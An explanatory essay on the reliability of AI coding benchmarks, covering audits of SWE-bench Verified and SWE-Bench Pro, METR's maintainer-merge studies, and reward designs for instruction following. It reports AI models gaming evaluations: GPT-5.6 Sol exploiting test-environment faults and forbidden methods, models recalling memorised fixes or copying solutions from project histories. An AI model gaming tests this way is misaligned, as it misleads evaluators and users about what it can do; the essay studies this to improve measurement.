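Software is the main field where programs check realistic work. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a project's code and a user's description of a fault, and writes a change to fix it. A program then runs tests the model hasn't seen. Some fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is fixed, while others check that the rest of the software still works. The change must pass all of them, so clear explanations or well-chosen headings don't affect the result.

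OpenAI helped create SWE-bench Verified in 2024, and three experts screened each candidate problem for unfair tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many unfair tests got through anyway. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of at least 59.4% of these problems.

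In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the description didn't mention. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. A correct solution that uses another name fails, much as a bolded sentence fails a plain text comparison. In another 18.8%, the tests covered functionality beyond what the description asked for. One description mentions a single missing solution to an equation, but the tests come from a change that fixed three faults.

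The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which it selected from those a strong model often failed. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit was also more likely to include tests that are too strict than tests that pass incomplete work, because a model tends to succeed on the lenient ones.

Strict tests can favor models that have seen the solutions, so a high score can partly reflect memory. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their official fixes. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't call for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes.

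OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents under human supervision judged 200 of these broken (27.4% of the public tasks). In a separate review with five engineers per task, the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

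This audit did check for tests that were too lenient. Low coverage lets incomplete fixes pass, so broken tasks can raise scores as well as lower them. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

The best pass rate on the public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passed only the sound ones would score at most 70%. In that case, at least 10 points of the 80.3% came from broken tasks, whether through lenient tests, lucky guesses or memory. Some models had also copied existing solutions from the projects' histories. Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark for that reason, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

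### Passing tests and being fit to merge

Even a sound test suite checks only whether the code works. Maintainers also expect a change to be readable, documented and consistent with the rest of the code before they merge it. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, compared the two standards in its *Research Update* (2025). It gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The agent's changes passed the original developers' tests in 38% of attempts (±19 points). METR staff then reviewed 15 changes, and none was fit to merge as it stood.

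Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or similar faults, and one didn't implement the core function correctly. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a change that had passed, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for the whole task. With so few cases, the result is suggestive at best. If half of such changes were fit to merge, there would be about a 6% chance of finding none in a sample of four.

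In March, METR (2026) published a larger study, in which four maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 changes by five models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers weren't told whether a person or a model had written a change, and they would have merged only 68% of the human-written ones.

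METR used this 68% as the standard for the models. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's changes, it scores 34/68, or 50%. On this scale the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests, compared with 35 points lower without the adjustment. About half of the changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. The models had only one attempt, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review.

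The maintainers' reasons included broken functions, damage to other parts of the software, verbose code, and failure to follow the project's conventions. Some of these are matters of style, which is part of the quality people want here because others will have to read and change the code later. A test suite has no style bias because it doesn't check style, so it can't measure this part of quality.

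METR found much less evidence than OpenAI that the tests reject good work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found an acceptable change for only one problem. The sample is small (one in 27 is compatible with a true rate of up to 19%), and the two organizations measured different things. OpenAI asked whether the tests could reject a working solution, while METR asked whether maintainers would merge a change that the tests had rejected. The results can differ because a change that fails an unfair test may also be too badly written to merge.

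### GPT-5.6 Sol and the cost of cheating

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes the test as more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

In June, METR (2026) reported that it could not get a reliable figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so often. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids. It detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same standard agent software.

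| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 | 5–40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13–11,400 |
| As successes | over 270 | – |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, although every row comes from the same runs. None of the three rules is clearly right. A cheating attempt isn't a completed task, but the model might have been able to do the task honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability. Leaving these attempts out removes all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide. METR doesn't consider any of the figures robust. It judged from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models. OpenAI had the right to approve METR's post before publication, but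 METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

These tasks were meant to have objective outcomes, but the result still depends on a judgment about which successes to count. METR could make that judgment only because it examined how Sol had reached its results. The pass rate alone would have made Sol look very capable. Sol's cheating may not have been a fixed trait, since METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

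Correcting for style would not help here, because length and formatting don't affect the score, and a regression can't estimate how well a model would have done honestly on a task if it cheated on every attempt. Evaluators can instead close gaps in the test environment, keep solutions out of reach and inspect successful runs. These measures are more urgent in training, which also reinforces undetected shortcuts. In its 2025 study, METR removed attempts in which the agent had found the original developer's solution online, but anyone training a model would have to do the same for far more attempts.

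### Putting a judge back

Programs can't check most of what readers care about in writing and advice, so attempts to extend checkable rewards to these tasks go back to using a model as the grader. *VerIF* (2025) adds a language model, QwQ-32B, to program checks so that training can also cover instructions with no simple test. Its main benchmarks all measure instruction following, so they don't show whether the model grader introduced a preference for length or formatting. In the medical rubric experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues, where a model did all the grading, answers almost tripled in length.

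Pyatkin and colleagues tried a combination that gives the judge less influence. A program first computes a reward V for the constraints an answer meets. A reward model trained on general preferences then gives the answer a score S, and the final reward is

F = V + 1 if V > 0 and S > 7,
F = V − 0.5 if V > 0 and S ≤ 7,
F = V if V ≤ 0.

The threshold was set at 7 because that is close to the reward model's average score. An answer that meets no constraint gains nothing from a high S, and raising S beyond 7 adds nothing. This limits how much a model can gain by adopting a style that the reward model scores highly, although doing so can still lift an answer from just below the threshold to above it.

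The reward model's score can also outweigh a constraint. If each constraint is worth one point, an answer that meets two constraints but scores 6 with the reward model gets 1.5 points in total, while an answer that meets only one but scores 8 gets 2. The model being trained may therefore learn to violate a constraint to produce a more appealing answer.

That fits the results. Training with the combined reward gave an AlpacaEval score of 31.6, close to the original 33.5, while training with the program's reward alone gave 21.3. But the IFBench score was only 30 with the combined reward, compared with 44.6 with the program's reward alone, so about three-quarters of the gain on unseen constraints disappeared. The two runs also differed in other settings, such as the number of answers sampled per prompt, which may explain part of the difference.

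The higher AlpacaEval score could reflect better answers, a return of the style its judge prefers, or both. The flower-shop failure suggests that the reward model had real faults to correct. But AlpacaEval can't separate the two explanations, and Pyatkin and colleagues don't report how the combined reward changed the length or formatting of ordinary answers.

Coding benchmarks have moved in the same direction. Artificial Analysis now runs FrontierCode, a benchmark from the company Cognition with 132 tasks in real open-source projects, which grades a change on whether a maintainer would merge it. This standard covers more of what users want than a test suite does, but a grader judging readability and convention can also favor code that merely looks careful. An evaluator could measure this bias much as Soumik did for written answers, by having the grader assess a plain version of a change and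 the same change with superfluous comments added.
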